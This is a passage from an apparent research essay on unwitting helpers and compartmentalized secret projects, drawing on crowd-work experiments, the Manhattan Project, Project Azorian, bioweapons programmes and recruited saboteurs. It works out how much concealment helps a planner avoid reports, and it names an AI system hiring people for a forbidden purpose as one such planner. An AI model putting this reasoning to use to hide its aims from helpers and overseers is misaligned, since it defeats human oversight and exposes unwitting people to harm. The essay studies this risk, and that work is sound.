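People who notice something wrong can also refuse to take part. Researchers can study this on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, because workers there choose jobs from a list and seldom know much about who is paying.

Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2014), in *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems*, ran experiments there with 1,140 workers. They posted a transcription job that asked people to type the text in an image. Under another name, they posted a referring job that sent workers to the transcription job and asked them to report back. Each job paid five cents. In one version, the image was a drawing of an obviously fake credit card, and the referring job asked workers to hand over the details. In another, the card looked real but was also fake. At least 140 people took part in each version.

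Cohn, Stoop and Rahman (2022), in *Disinformation for Hire*, made the harm more explicit. They hired 1,200 experienced American workers to draw an accurate graph of COVID-19 infections. Five days later they offered the same people a second job, graphing COVID-19 deaths. They asked some to draw the graph accurately, some to do so for half the pay, and some to make the death figures look lower than they were. They told all of them before they accepted that the graph would be posted on Facebook and Twitter. The researchers never posted the graphs and told the workers about the experiment afterwards.

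| Experiment | Job | Pay | Workers who completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasecki and colleagues | Transcribe an image and click "done" | $0.05 | 73.8% |
| Lasecki and colleagues | Hand over details of an obviously fake card | $0.05 | 62.1% |
| Lasecki and colleagues | Hand over details of a real-looking card | $0.05 | 32.8% |
| Cohn and colleagues | Draw an accurate graph | $1.20 | 70% |
| Cohn and colleagues | Draw an accurate graph | $0.60 | 51% |
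| Cohn and colleagues | Draw a falsified graph | $1.20 | 61% |

Many people fail to finish online jobs for ordinary reasons such as lack of time, so completion rates mean little without a comparison. The real-looking card cut completion by almost half relative to the fake one. The falsified graph cut it by only 13% relative to the accurate one, and with samples of this size the true reduction could plausibly be from 4% to 21%. Halving the pay reduced completion more than asking people to lie did.

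On average, the workers who falsified the graph removed 11,814 deaths, or 52% of the official total. Many of them probably thought the job was wrong. Cohn and his colleagues showed the instructions to a separate group of workers with similar experience, and 44.8% called the job morally unacceptable. If a similar share of the workers in the experiment disapproved, and only they declined on moral grounds, roughly seven in ten of those who disapproved did the job anyway.

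The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell what caused the gap between their results. A stolen card has an identifiable victim, while a misleading graph does a little harm to many people. Cohn and his colleagues also paid much more and had already hired the same workers for an honest job to build credibility. Either the higher pay or the earlier job could have made people more willing.

*The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2015) reports a later version of the card experiment, in which about a third of workers would again pass on potentially sensitive information. Paying more could double that share, so some refusals depended on the amount offered rather than on a firm principle.

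These results also give a rough idea of how many more helpers a planner can recruit by hiding the signs of harm. Going by the completion rates, an innocent-looking version of the card job attracted nearly twice as many helpers as the suspicious one, but an honest version of the graph job attracted only 15% more than the dishonest one. Where people are willing to do harmful work for ordinary pay, telling them less does little for recruitment, although it may still reduce the number who could later tell others its purpose.

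### Workers who quietly disobeyed

In another part of the 2014 study, the referring job told workers what to type in the transcription job. When the handwriting could be read as several words, 75.0% of workers told to type "sun" completed the job, about the same as without instructions. "Sun" became the most common answer, although the word was "fun" and workers without instructions most often guessed "gun".

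When the image clearly showed the word "length", significantly fewer people completed the job. Of those who did, only 28% typed "sun" as instructed. The rest typed the right answer.

It is unclear whether they objected to the instruction, misunderstood it or trusted what they saw. Whatever the reason, a helper can accept a planner's job, take the money and do something else. A worker who cannot tell that an instruction is wrong is more likely to follow it, so concealment helps a planner who wants obedience. However, the same worker will also follow an instruction that the planner got wrong by accident.

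### Refusing without reporting

These refusals don't show that anyone would have reported the job to people able to stop it. On Mechanical Turk, a worker who dislikes a job can leave it and pick another. Lasecki and colleagues say that their results do not show why people declined. Some may have feared a trick or the loss of their accounts, and that fear could also keep a person from reporting the job.

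Some workers did contact the researchers about the suspicious job, but the paper does not give their number. It calls such workers "beneficent" because they did more than the job required. But the researchers were playing the attacker, so in a real attack these messages would have gone to the planner, much as an employee's report to a supervisor can end up with the boss who is running the fraud.

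The share of people who report matters far more to a planner than the share who refuse. Of every 100 people offered the card job, about 29 seem to have refused because the card looked real (62.1 minus 32.8). If 1% of those refusers had reported the offer, the chance of a report per approach would be about 0.3%, and a planner who made 200 approaches would have a 56% chance of avoiding any report. If 10% had reported it, the planner's chance would fall to about 0.3%. The observed refusals fit both assumptions equally well.

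Cohn and colleagues also note that workers in the graph experiment had a financial reason not to report, because a Mechanical Turk worker who reports an unethical job gives up the pay for it. They asked 400 other workers to predict how many people in a hundred would agree to falsify the graph under different rules. The average forecast was 70 under the existing rules, 58 if the platform paid a reward for reporting and 49 if it suspended the accounts of workers who did unethical jobs. Nobody tested either measure on real workers, and the forecasts don't cover how many would report the job.

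It is also uncertain whether these experiments overstate or understate how readily people would refuse. The workers were nearly anonymous and had no colleagues watching them, which may have made them feel less responsible. Cohn and his colleagues suggest that competition may have a similar effect, since a worker may assume that somebody else will take the job. But the workers could also refuse without losing a regular wage, and an employee who depends on one may find it harder to refuse. Each job lasted minutes, so the experiments don't show what helpers would do after months of growing suspicion.

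### Ten minutes of work each

The experiments on refusal measure whether people will do a piece of work, but not whether many pieces can be combined into a useful result. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a trial of such combining, which the research organization Ought ran in late 2018. Ought was studying "factored cognition", the idea that people or machines could solve hard problems by splitting them into parts that make sense on their own. Someone solving one part of a physics problem, for example, would not need to know that it came from physics. According to Ought's *Progress update* (2018), the trial let researchers see how people would divide a problem if nobody imposed a particular structure on them.

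In the trial, 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles that required a computer program. Each worked for ten minutes, then handed over to someone who had not seen the work. They shared a document for notes and an editor for code. A website automatically checked each group's final answers.

One of the players would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone. The groups spent a total of 48 hours on the 40 problems they started. Their average of 72 minutes per problem was within that range, but they solved only four.

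This comparison is rough. The work was spread unevenly, and only 25 of the 40 problems had chains of more than five people, so many attempts may have ended too soon. Goldhaber and Evans call the relay "probably less efficient" but stress that they did not rigorously compare it with people working alone. They also could not tell how much the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software hurt the results.

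In the longest chain, 41 people worked in turn on one problem for ten minutes each, almost seven hours in total. The program had an error in a single line, which was still there when the last player finished. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the code, and ten minutes was too short for that. Adding more players did not help much, because each of them started with the same disadvantage. In another case, the answer was still wrong after 13 attempts, though only by one hundred-millionth of a unit.

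Notes from earlier players were of limited help. A participant who commented on the report recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything people had tried but not what to do next. Reading them sometimes took the whole ten minutes. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear, separate task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which he could do without understanding the whole problem. Players also began marking which notes to ignore, and some spent their turns tidying the document instead of working on the problem.

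The more time each person spends reading notes, the more people a job needs. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes of useful work and each person has ten minutes. If no one needs time to catch up, six people can finish it. If each needs five minutes to read the notes, the job takes twelve people, and if each needs eight, it takes thirty. If reading takes all ten minutes, the job can't be finished by any number of people because no one has time left to work.

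This increases the risk of exposure as well as the time needed. If each of thirty unwitting helpers carries a tenth of the risk of a witting participant, together they are three times as risky as one trusted person doing the whole job alone. Dividing the work more finely therefore reduces the risk only up to a point, which comes sooner when the parts depend heavily on one another.

Some work can improve even when nobody fully understands it. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, an experiment mentioned in the discussion under Goldhaber and Evans's report, people took turns using a tool and their strategies improved, although they could pass on only limited information. Passing on a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because it discouraged them from experimenting. But trial and error works only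 for people who can see whether a change has improved the result, and a planner who hides the purpose often has to hide the measure of success too.

Unlike unwitting helpers, the relay players could see the full problem and discuss it in the notes, but they lacked the time to absorb it. Someone who did not know the goal would probably have had more trouble finding the faulty line. Mosaic, other software that Ought used for experiments in 2019, came closer to compartmentalization because it showed each user only one sub-task. Unpaid programmers working on puzzles are still very different from helpers in a real secret effort, who may work for years, gain experience and meet the planner.

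### Plans that nobody can revise

A crowdsourcing workflow is a plan, fixed in advance, for dividing a job among people who may never meet. One worker might draft a paragraph, others might correct it, and others might vote on the corrections. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming* describes one advantage in software, where small tasks with ready-made tools let new contributors start without first learning a project's structure.

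Such workflows cause difficulty when the plan turns out to be wrong. *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018) examined how they constrain complex work. According to 1cademy's *Implications for Future Design (How Crowdsourcing Workflows Constrain Complex Work)*, a student summary of the research, workflows fit badly where events are unpredictable and goals change as the work goes on, though the structure they provide is still useful. Retelny and her colleagues were therefore arguing only that a plan drawn up beforehand cannot anticipate everything in complex work.

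Workers may discover problems that the planner did not foresee, as Hayek's argument about local knowledge suggests. But their instructions cover only their own step, and they may have no way to warn the people whose steps depend on theirs. The error then passes to later steps, and other people may build on it before someone sees enough of the whole to recognize it.

Having several people do the same task catches only some of these errors. If ten workers transcribe the same word, a majority vote will usually remove one person's slip, but not a mistake that all ten make because they received the same bad instructions. For example, if ten assistants in Glasgow had each been told to pump air out for two and a half hours, they would all have agreed with one another.

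Duplicate checks also show the work to more people. Lasecki and colleagues worked through an example in which each additional worker makes a correct majority more likely but adds the same amount to the risk of exposing private information. When they weighted accuracy and exposure equally, the best number of workers was eleven. That figure depends on their assumptions, but each added worker improves accuracy less than the one before, while the risk keeps growing. They also observe that splitting a task to hide its content may worsen the results when the work requires context, and that workers who coordinate can put the pieces back together.

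When work passes from person to person, one bad contribution can also spoil what a much larger group did before, and it needs to get past only the people who check that step. Wikipedia can undo such damage because it keeps every earlier version. Lasecki and his colleagues knew of few workflows on Mechanical Turk that did the same. A planner could keep a similar history, but investigators could find it.

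Feedback from the person who wants the result can fix a failing plan. 1cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, a student summary of research on plans that crowd workers helped create, reports that jobs succeeded when the requester edited the plan and commented on the work. Without this, workers had to design and write with little idea of what the requester wanted. Both student summaries are second-hand and give no success rates, so they are better evidence for the explanation than for the size of the effect.

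Software designers now face similar choices about how to divide work. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) draws on 107 papers to adapt crowdsourcing methods to chains of language models, which produce a result in several steps.

In a secret effort, a planner who steps in to correct the work may reveal its purpose, a risk that an ordinary requester does not face. The planner could delegate corrections to supervisors, but each supervisor would have to know enough about the aim to recognize a bad result. The more often the plan needs changing, the more witting participants the effort is likely to need.

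## Case histories of large compartmentalized projects

Governments have divided secret work among far more people than any experimenter could, and historians can now read many of the files. The largest example is the Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran from 1942 to build the first atomic bombs. Its history shows how much compartmentalization helped keep the work secret, and what people failed to learn because of it.

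### Who knew about the atomic bomb

About 130,000 people were involved in building the atomic bomb, according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves directed the project. Scientists under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer designed the weapon at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the kind of uranium it needed.

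Most of the workforce did not know what the work was for. *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman's memoir of working there as a young man, describes several levels of knowledge at Oak Ridge. The ordinary staff had no idea what they were doing. Their superiors knew that they were separating uranium, but not how the bomb would work or how powerful it would be. So a manager could know part of the secret and still lack facts that mattered to his own job.

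The Army's official history of the Manhattan Project, quoted in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *A Secrecy Sieve*, records more than 1,500 investigations of loose talk or leaked information since September 1943, and corrective action in more than 1,200 breaches of the rules on classified material. Most of the 1,500 leaks were inadvertent, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Media Censorship*. If the 1,500 cases fell within about two years, there was roughly one for every 170 person-years of work, some 1,400 times the lowest leak rate in Grimes's paper.

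The two rates measure different things. Grimes estimated how often somebody makes a disclosure that ends the secret, while the Army counted every careless remark it heard about. Most careless remarks reach nobody who could use them. At Grimes's lowest rate, his formula implies that 130,000 people would have about a 29% chance of keeping a secret for three years even if all of them knew it, which makes the project's secrecy look less remarkable than it sounds.

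Some of the talk reached print in March 1944, when the *Cleveland Press* reporter John W. Raper wrote about a "forbidden city" near Santa Fe. The historian Alex Wellerstein, interviewed in WQXR's *Manhattan Project*, says Raper pieced the story together from local rumours about a camp of scientists. The Atomic Heritage Foundation notes that the report correctly gave the name and location of Los Alamos, identified Oppenheimer as its director and hinted at work on explosives. History News Network reports Wellerstein's view that the Army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an "open secret" in Washington before August 1945, but the director of the wartime Office of Censorship called it the best-kept single secret of the war.

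Whether he was right depends on whom one asks about.

| Who | What they learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders in Washington | The Army was working on an atomic weapon | Before the Army used it |
| Readers of the *Cleveland Press* | Oppenheimer ran a guarded laboratory at Los Alamos | March 1944 |
| Soviet intelligence | Technical details from scientists on the project | By spring 1945 at the latest |
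| Most of the workforce and the public | The purpose | August 1945 |
| British and American investigators | Klaus Fuchs had spied for the Soviet Union | 1949 |

Bystanders picked up clues too. The physicists at Princeton had orders not to buy tickets to Albuquerque at the small local station, where a run of them would look odd. Feynman decided that if everyone else went elsewhere, he could safely buy his there. When he did, the clerk concluded that the crates of equipment the physicists had been shipping to Albuquerque for weeks must be for him. The clerk knew where the crates were going but presumably not why. Fear of such clues also affected where the Army built its production reactors. In an oral history from the Atomic Heritage Foundation, a speaker recalls that they went to Washington State partly because traces of radioactivity might have reached Knoxville and revealed the secret. The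 new site covered 500,000 acres instead of 60,000.

The government itself told the public about the project. On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it published a detailed official account known as the Smyth Report. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives several reasons, including a belief that citizens of a democracy ought to know. A practical reason was that tens of thousands of former employees were about to start talking, and a single approved report would show them what they could say. The project's leaders evidently did not expect employees to stay silent after the war.

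### Spies among those who knew

Spies gave Soviet intelligence technical material from the project before the Smyth Report was published. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* puts the total they passed at about 10,000 pages. The most important spies, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, were both physicists with communist beliefs. Hall was nineteen when he approached a Soviet representative in New York and offered his help. Others supplied plans of the Oak Ridge plant and a sample of part of a bomb's triggering mechanism.

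Two spies each gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. The second copy gave Soviet scientists some confidence that the first was not American disinformation, which mattered because they had reason to think they would be executed if their first test failed. They copied the design. The spying probably saved them some time, although they could have built a bomb without it within a few years.

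Compartmentalization could do little about Fuchs and Hall, because they needed secret information to do their jobs. The project also could not be selective about talent, so it employed people whom a more cautious planner would have rejected. Inside Los Alamos, the physicists talked freely. Newcomers heard everything the theorists had worked out so far, and Hans Bethe, the senior man in Feynman's division, tested his ideas by arguing with Feynman. The Army's policy was to keep the laboratory's information in one place, so the main barrier was around the site rather than between the people in it. This helped the physicists correct one another, but it also gave any spy among them access to more information.

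Feynman also describes how poorly the papers were protected from insiders. At first the staff kept them in wooden cabinets with ordinary padlocks, which he picked and complained about at meetings. After the war he guessed the combination to a colleague's nine cabinets, which held a copy of every document in the laboratory's library. He enjoyed telling these stories and may have embellished them, but the volume of paper that reached Moscow suggests that his account is broadly right.

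Klaus Fuchs's spying on the Manhattan Project was itself a secret effort, run by a few people and hidden from the Army. His colleagues did not expose it. Feynman was his friend from the dormitory and once borrowed the car in which Fuchs carried secrets to Santa Fe. Investigators identified Fuchs only in 1949, when they decrypted cables the Soviets had written about his spying and matched the details to his movements. He confessed after several interviews.

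### What Oak Ridge had not been told

The best-known example of compartmentalization hindering work on the Manhattan Project comes from Richard Feynman. Oak Ridge had to measure how much uranium-235 its samples contained. Los Alamos sent instructions, but the Oak Ridge staff never got the measurement right. The physicist Emilio Segrè said he would have to go and see what they were doing. The Army objected that a visit would break its information policy, and gave way only when he insisted.

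As Segrè walked through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they said they would. When he asked whether it would explode, they were astonished. The Army complained that the workers were now upset, which was why nobody should have told them anything.

Army officers had considered the danger of an accidental chain reaction. They knew roughly how much material a bomb required, and that the plant would never hold that much. But they did not know that a far smaller quantity could start a deadly reaction in water. Physicists at Los Alamos knew this but did not know how the plant stored its material, and the plant's staff did not know that their storage was dangerous. Because nobody had all the facts, nobody knew to ask whether the storage was safe. Segrè found the problem only because he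 was visiting the plant for another reason.

Oppenheimer then sent Feynman, who found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed large lots of boxes in one room but not those on the other side of the wall. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff a set of safety rules without explaining the reasons. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules unless they understood how the process worked, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant unless the staff were told. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed.

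The explanation seems to have achieved more than the rules would have. Oak Ridge set up small groups to make their own calculations, and engineers redesigned the plant. When Feynman returned to look at the plans, he could not read the symbols. He pointed at one at random and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck, expecting to hear that the symbol was a window. The engineers traced the pipes through the drawings and told him he had found a fault. He had no idea what the fault was, but the engineers could see it because they now knew what the design had to prevent.

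This account rests on the memory of Feynman, a gifted storyteller. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge, but not what anybody said there. His claim that the plant would have blown up if nobody had intervened is an opinion about something that didn't happen. The story does support the narrower but still important conclusion that the staff were handling the material in a way that physicists elsewhere in the project recognized at once as dangerous, and that they had not heard of the danger because of Army policy.

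### Faster calculations

Feynman compares the output of a Los Alamos group before and after its members learned what their work was for. The group used IBM punched-card machines to calculate how much energy the bomb would release. The Army had chosen clever young men with engineering ability for the work and told them nothing about it. They punched cards with numbers they didn't understand, and completed three problems in nine months. Feynman took over and asked for permission to explain the project, which Oppenheimer obtained from the security staff. After Feynman's lecture, the group completed nine problems in three months. They improved the method, invented several of the programs and worked at night without supervision.

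That is a ninefold increase in the monthly rate, but the lecture was not the only change. Feynman's predecessor, Stanley Frankel, had been playing with the machines instead of supervising, so the group gained an attentive manager at about the same time. It also began to run two or three problems through the machines at once. If running three at once tripled the output, the lecture, the new manager and ordinary practice would together account for only a threefold increase. But the group may have made some of these improvements because its members now understood the work. Feynman believed that telling them was all it took, but his account doesn't prove it.

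A later episode is harder to credit to management. Shortly before the first bomb test, the group had about a month to finish one calculation. Feynman returned from three days away after his wife's death to find the men running several sets of cards instead of one. They had noticed that a mistake on one card spread only to its neighbours in each cycle, so they could correct it by running a small, fast deck of about ten cards around the error while the full deck of fifty carried on. Nobody had asked them to do this. Knowing that the numbers described a bomb gave them more reason to look for ways to save a few days, though clever people might have spotted the pattern without knowing that.

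Dividing the work could speed it up. Before the machines arrived, Feynman and his colleagues tested their procedure on a room of women with desk calculators. One only multiplied, another only added and a third only cubed, and they passed index cards along. They worked much faster than when each person did every step, and matched the speed predicted for the machines. They did not need to understand one another's work because the physicists had worked out every step beforehand. The relay of programmers described earlier did badly because each programmer first had to understand what the others had done. Limited knowledge became a problem later, when someone needed to improve the procedure.

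Feynman also helped another team by moving between groups. Before Los Alamos opened, his boss at Princeton, Robert Wilson, sent him to Chicago to have each team explain its problem to him. One team had been stuck for three months, and with Feynman's suggestion it solved the problem in half an hour. He called himself very lucky, and a single success doesn't show how often such visits would help.

Many scientists disliked the restrictions regardless of their effects. Harris (2021), in *How nuclear information has been hidden*, a review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, notes that many physicists at Los Alamos thought secrecy contrary to scientific ideals. We can't tell from this how much time the project lost. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, writes that General Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but as only one of many critical components. The scientists designed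 and built the weapons in less than three years. There was no open version of the project for comparison, so nobody can say whether they would have finished months earlier without the restrictions or hardly any earlier.

### The submarine and the stolen document

In March 1968 a Soviet submarine, K-129, sank in the Pacific with nuclear missiles aboard. The CIA decided to raise it in an operation called Project Azorian. The agency needed a huge ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, and a cover story for keeping it in the middle of the ocean for weeks. The billionaire Howard Hughes agreed to let people believe he was mining minerals from the seabed.

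The cover story drew attention to the ship but also gave people an explanation for it. Invention & Technology's *Top Secret* describes Soviet vessels watching the operation closely in 1974 without understanding it. The naval writer Norman Polmar told the *Honolulu Star-Advertiser* that the cover story even prompted others to look further into seabed mining. A cover story of this sort has an advantage over telling people nothing, because people who see a strange ship may stop wondering about it once they have a plausible explanation.

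It also let outsiders work on the project without knowing its purpose. SPYSCAPE's *The CIA Heist of a Russian Nuclear Sub* mentions a team of 85 engineers and security officers who worked on the design from an office near Los Angeles airport. Building and supplying the ship must have taken many more people.

None of them is known to have exposed the project. In June 1974, just before the ship sailed, burglars broke into the offices of Hughes's Summa Corporation and stole secret papers, including one that linked Hughes to the CIA and the ship. According to the CIA's *The Exposing of Project Azorian*, the agency was desperate to recover the document and called in the FBI, which brought in the Los Angeles police. The search attracted attention, and by autumn reporters were hearing rumours. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that the police were to negotiate with the burglars using a million dollars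 of federal money as bait, and that the *Los Angeles Times* got the story from contacts in either the FBI or the police.

The burglars had created a risk, but the attempt to contain it spread the secret further, because each agency that joined the search added people who knew there was something to find. CIA director William Colby then appealed personally to journalists who had learned of the project, and they kept quiet for a time. The *Los Angeles Times* published its story in early February 1975. The Naval Institute gives 8 January, but the CIA and press coverage from the time both point to February.

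That first story did not immediately ruin the plan. Time's *The Great Submarine Snatch* calls the story garbled, because it put the submarine in the Atlantic, and reports the CIA's claim that the Soviet Union had not noticed it. Soviet behaviour is consistent with that claim, though the claim also suited the agency. According to the National Security Archive's *Project Azorian*, the columnist Jack Anderson and the *New York Times* reporter Seymour Hersh gave fuller accounts on 18 and 19 March. By late June a Soviet ship was guarding the site.

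Exposure came too late to stop the first attempt, which had already raised part of the submarine in 1974. Another section had been lost, and the *Glomar Explorer* was preparing to go back for it. The CIA's *Project Azorian* records that the White House cancelled this second mission once the ship's cover story had been exposed. It is hard to judge from outside whether the first mission was worth the effort. When the CIA released an internal history, the researcher Matthew Aid told *The Moscow Times* that it left out what the United States had gained.

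### Learning inside covert weapons programmes

Unlike Azorian, which had a fixed plan and needed secrecy for a few years, weapons programmes often run for decades and have to solve unforeseen problems. In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation, examined five biological weapons programmes: those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She interviewed former participants in the American and Soviet programmes. In her view, all five achieved much less than their money and materials would suggest, mainly because they were bad at producing and sharing knowledge.

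Her argument extends Polanyi's point about tacit knowledge from individuals to organizations. According to the extracts in *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, teams on complex projects develop what she calls communal knowledge, which is spread among the members so that no one has all of it. They build it by working near one another, moving between departments and talking informally. Restricting people to knowledge of their own task interferes with all three, and a planner cannot collect communal knowledge centrally.

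The clearest case is a Soviet programme in which the authorities decided not to link units at the same level, so that no individual would know much about the programme. The lack of links caused severe problems when work passed from one unit to another on its way from research to production. Security measures could also make a group lose knowledge it already had. Philip Egert, one of the reviewers in Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, cites Aum Shinrikyo, which lost know-how when it moved its operations out of Tokyo for security reasons.

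In the Soviet and Iraqi programmes and in Aum Shinrikyo, failure brought harsh punishment, so fearful staff reported false results to please their superiors. A planner in that position receives false information instead of corrections. Secrecy makes the deception easier because fewer colleagues can check a claim.

It is hard to tell how much of the poor performance was due to secrecy. Ouagrham-Gormley, in a 2012 article also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that covert programmes suffer more because concealment restricts the spread of knowledge, but she also blames political interference, shortages and bad management. The American programme ended before the United States signed the treaty banning such weapons, so it never had to hide from the treaty's other members, yet it still produced little. Lynn Eden, who introduces the roundtable, attributes this to low priority, repeated reorganization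 and poor coordination. The Soviet programme continued in secret after the treaty and still produced hundreds of tons of material. Secrecy seems to have harmed production less than it harmed the newer and less predictable work, where Ouagrham-Gormley finds the programme's main failure.

A comparison of five programmes that differed in wealth, size and aims cannot separate these causes. The Soviet decision about links between units is better evidence than the programmes' overall results because it connects one security rule to one kind of failure.

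### Secret patents and the inventions that did not follow

The economist Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, measured an effect of secrecy across thousands of cases. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret. It issued about 11,200 such orders, covering roughly one in 25 patents filed. An inventor who disobeyed could lose the patent and face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The government lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945.

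A simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents would misleadingly suggest that secrecy encouraged invention, because officials picked out the more important inventions, which later patents cited more often than others of the same age and type. Gross instead compared early secrecy orders with late ones, which lasted for different lengths of time because all the orders ended at once. An order on an application from 1940 or 1941 delayed the patent by about two and a half years on average, while one on an application from 1945 caused almost no delay. If secrecy held back later invention, the early secret patents should have done worse than the late ones, relative to ordinary patents of the same year and field.

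Among firms without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive at least one later citation than those filed in 1940. The gap came mainly from citations by inventions filed three or four years afterwards, and then it faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on work rather than a permanent loss of ideas. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern, so the selection of important inventions probably doesn't explain the result. Citations are an imperfect measure, since the Patent Office began printing them only in 1947 and its own examiners chose most of them. But an examiner who cites a patent has judged the two inventions to be closely related.

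The restrictions also seem to have kept the ideas from the public and from other inventors who might have built on them. Gross traced more than a thousand words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Words from the secret patents became much more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when the secrecy orders ended.

Firms with government research contracts showed no detectable loss. They could ask for permission to share a secret invention with, for example, a military supplier, which suggests that the damage came from cutting off people who could have used the idea. They also had a government customer and wartime funding, so permission to share may not be the whole explanation. Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents because they stayed secret after 1945, so his results are not direct evidence about the bomb project.

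His study also measures a different loss from the one at Oak Ridge. The inventors knew what their inventions were for, but secrecy hid the inventions from outsiders who might have improved on them. The government did not know who those outsiders were. A planner can ask whether a particular helper should know more, but cannot list the outsiders who would have had a useful idea.

### Powers that other planners lack

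The most damaging disclosures in these cases came from Fuchs and Hall, who knew what they were working on, and from burglars in Los Angeles who had nothing to do with Azorian, rather than from unwitting helpers. Keeping the Oak Ridge staff ignorant was no defence against such people, although it may have prevented other leaks that nobody can count. The knowledge lost to secrecy concerned mistakes and improvements that the planners had not thought of. Officers at Oak Ridge would not have known to ask about water, and Feynman did not ask for a faster way to correct the cards.

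The planners also had a great deal of help keeping their secrets. At Los Alamos, censors read the mail under a nominally voluntary arrangement that Feynman considered illegal. Soldiers woke a member of one of Feynman's groups in the night and questioned him under bright lights because of his father's supposed politics. The Army could follow up 1,500 cases of loose talk, the Patent Office could threaten inventors with prison, and the CIA called the police when burglars took its document.

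Loyalty mattered as much as force in keeping these projects secret. When Wilson first approached Feynman, he told him the secret before asking him to join. Feynman refused but promised not to tell anyone. Within minutes he began to think about what would happen if Germany built the bomb first, and he went to the meeting that afternoon. Few planners can expect someone who has just turned them down to protect the secret. Azorian took place in peacetime and had less of this goodwill to draw on. Editors held the story for a while at Colby's request, but then published it.

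The greatest difference is who would have received a worker's report. The Manhattan Project's leaders did want to avoid political oversight at home, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that they put this ahead of stopping spies. But a worker at Oak Ridge who grew suspicious and went to the police or the FBI would have been telling people on the project's side. If the planner were a private group, or an AI system that hired people for a forbidden purpose, the same report could end the effort. Such a planner would probably lose at least as much knowledge by dividing the work, and would gain less secrecy.

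## People hired for tasks whose purpose they do not know

The planners of the Manhattan Project could rely on the police and the courts. Governments acting secretly abroad cannot, and private planners seldom can. Both have sometimes hired strangers for a single job and told them little about it, so that the strangers could reveal little if the police caught them. Since early 2026, AI systems have also been able to hire people through a website built for that purpose.

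### A killing presented as a prank

On 13 February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, half-brother of North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, in an airport terminal in Kuala Lumpur. He died on the way to hospital. The women were Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam. Both said they thought they were filming a prank for a video show, and that the men who hired them had already paid them to play similar tricks on other strangers.

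Airport cameras recorded the attack. Police arrested Doan two days later, when she returned to the airport, and Siti Aisyah the day after that. Police also named as suspects four North Korean men who had left Malaysia on the day of the killing. No court has tried the four men, and North Korea denied involvement.

What the women knew is still unsettled because the court never decided whether their story about the prank was true. Prosecutors argued that they had hurried to wash their hands because they knew the liquid was dangerous, and in 2018 the judge found enough evidence of a conspiracy to make them present a defence. In March 2019, prosecutors withdrew the murder charge against Siti Aisyah without giving a reason. Doan pleaded guilty to a lesser charge in April and left prison in May.

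If the women did not know they were taking part in a killing, their ignorance protected the organizers. The women could not have warned anyone beforehand, and by the time they could describe the men who had hired them, the suspects were out of reach. The organizers needed secrecy only until the attack was over and they had flown out. Police still identified suspects within days, so the arrangement protected the organizers from arrest more than from suspicion. The women's ignorance did not hide the killing itself, which happened in public and on camera. It may even have made the women easier to catch, since someone who doesn't know she has committed a crime has no reason to avoid the scene.

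### Recruits for sabotage

Since 2024, prosecutors in several European countries have charged people who were recruited online with committing arson and other sabotage on behalf of Russia, which denies responsibility. Most of them knew they were committing a crime, but not necessarily who wanted it done or why.

In March 2024, men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held goods bound for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a young British man, had arranged the attack with contacts on Telegram, whom prosecutors linked to the Russian mercenary group Wagner. He did not go to the warehouse, and the men who lit the fire got the job through another recruit. Investigators recovered messages and a video of the attack. Earl and the other recruit admitted offences under Britain's National Security Act, and in 2025 a jury convicted three more men of aggravated arson. That charge did not require prosecutors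 to prove that the three knew who had ordered the fire. The Telegram contacts did not stand trial.

In May 2024, a fire broke out in an IKEA shop in Vilnius. Lithuanian prosecutors accused two Ukrainian teenagers, who they said had been promised €10,000 and a used BMW. They said they had traced the order through intermediaries to Russian military intelligence. In 2025 a court convicted one of the teenagers, but here too the people at the top of the chain were not on trial.

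An arsonist who does not know his client is only partly an unwitting helper, whereas the women in Kuala Lumpur were, by their own account, fully unwitting. The arsonist knows that the act is criminal, so he has a reason to keep quiet. His lack of information about the organizers limits what he can tell the police, but it does not make the fire harder to notice or him harder to find. Court records leave out recruits who were not caught.

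### An AI system as the employer

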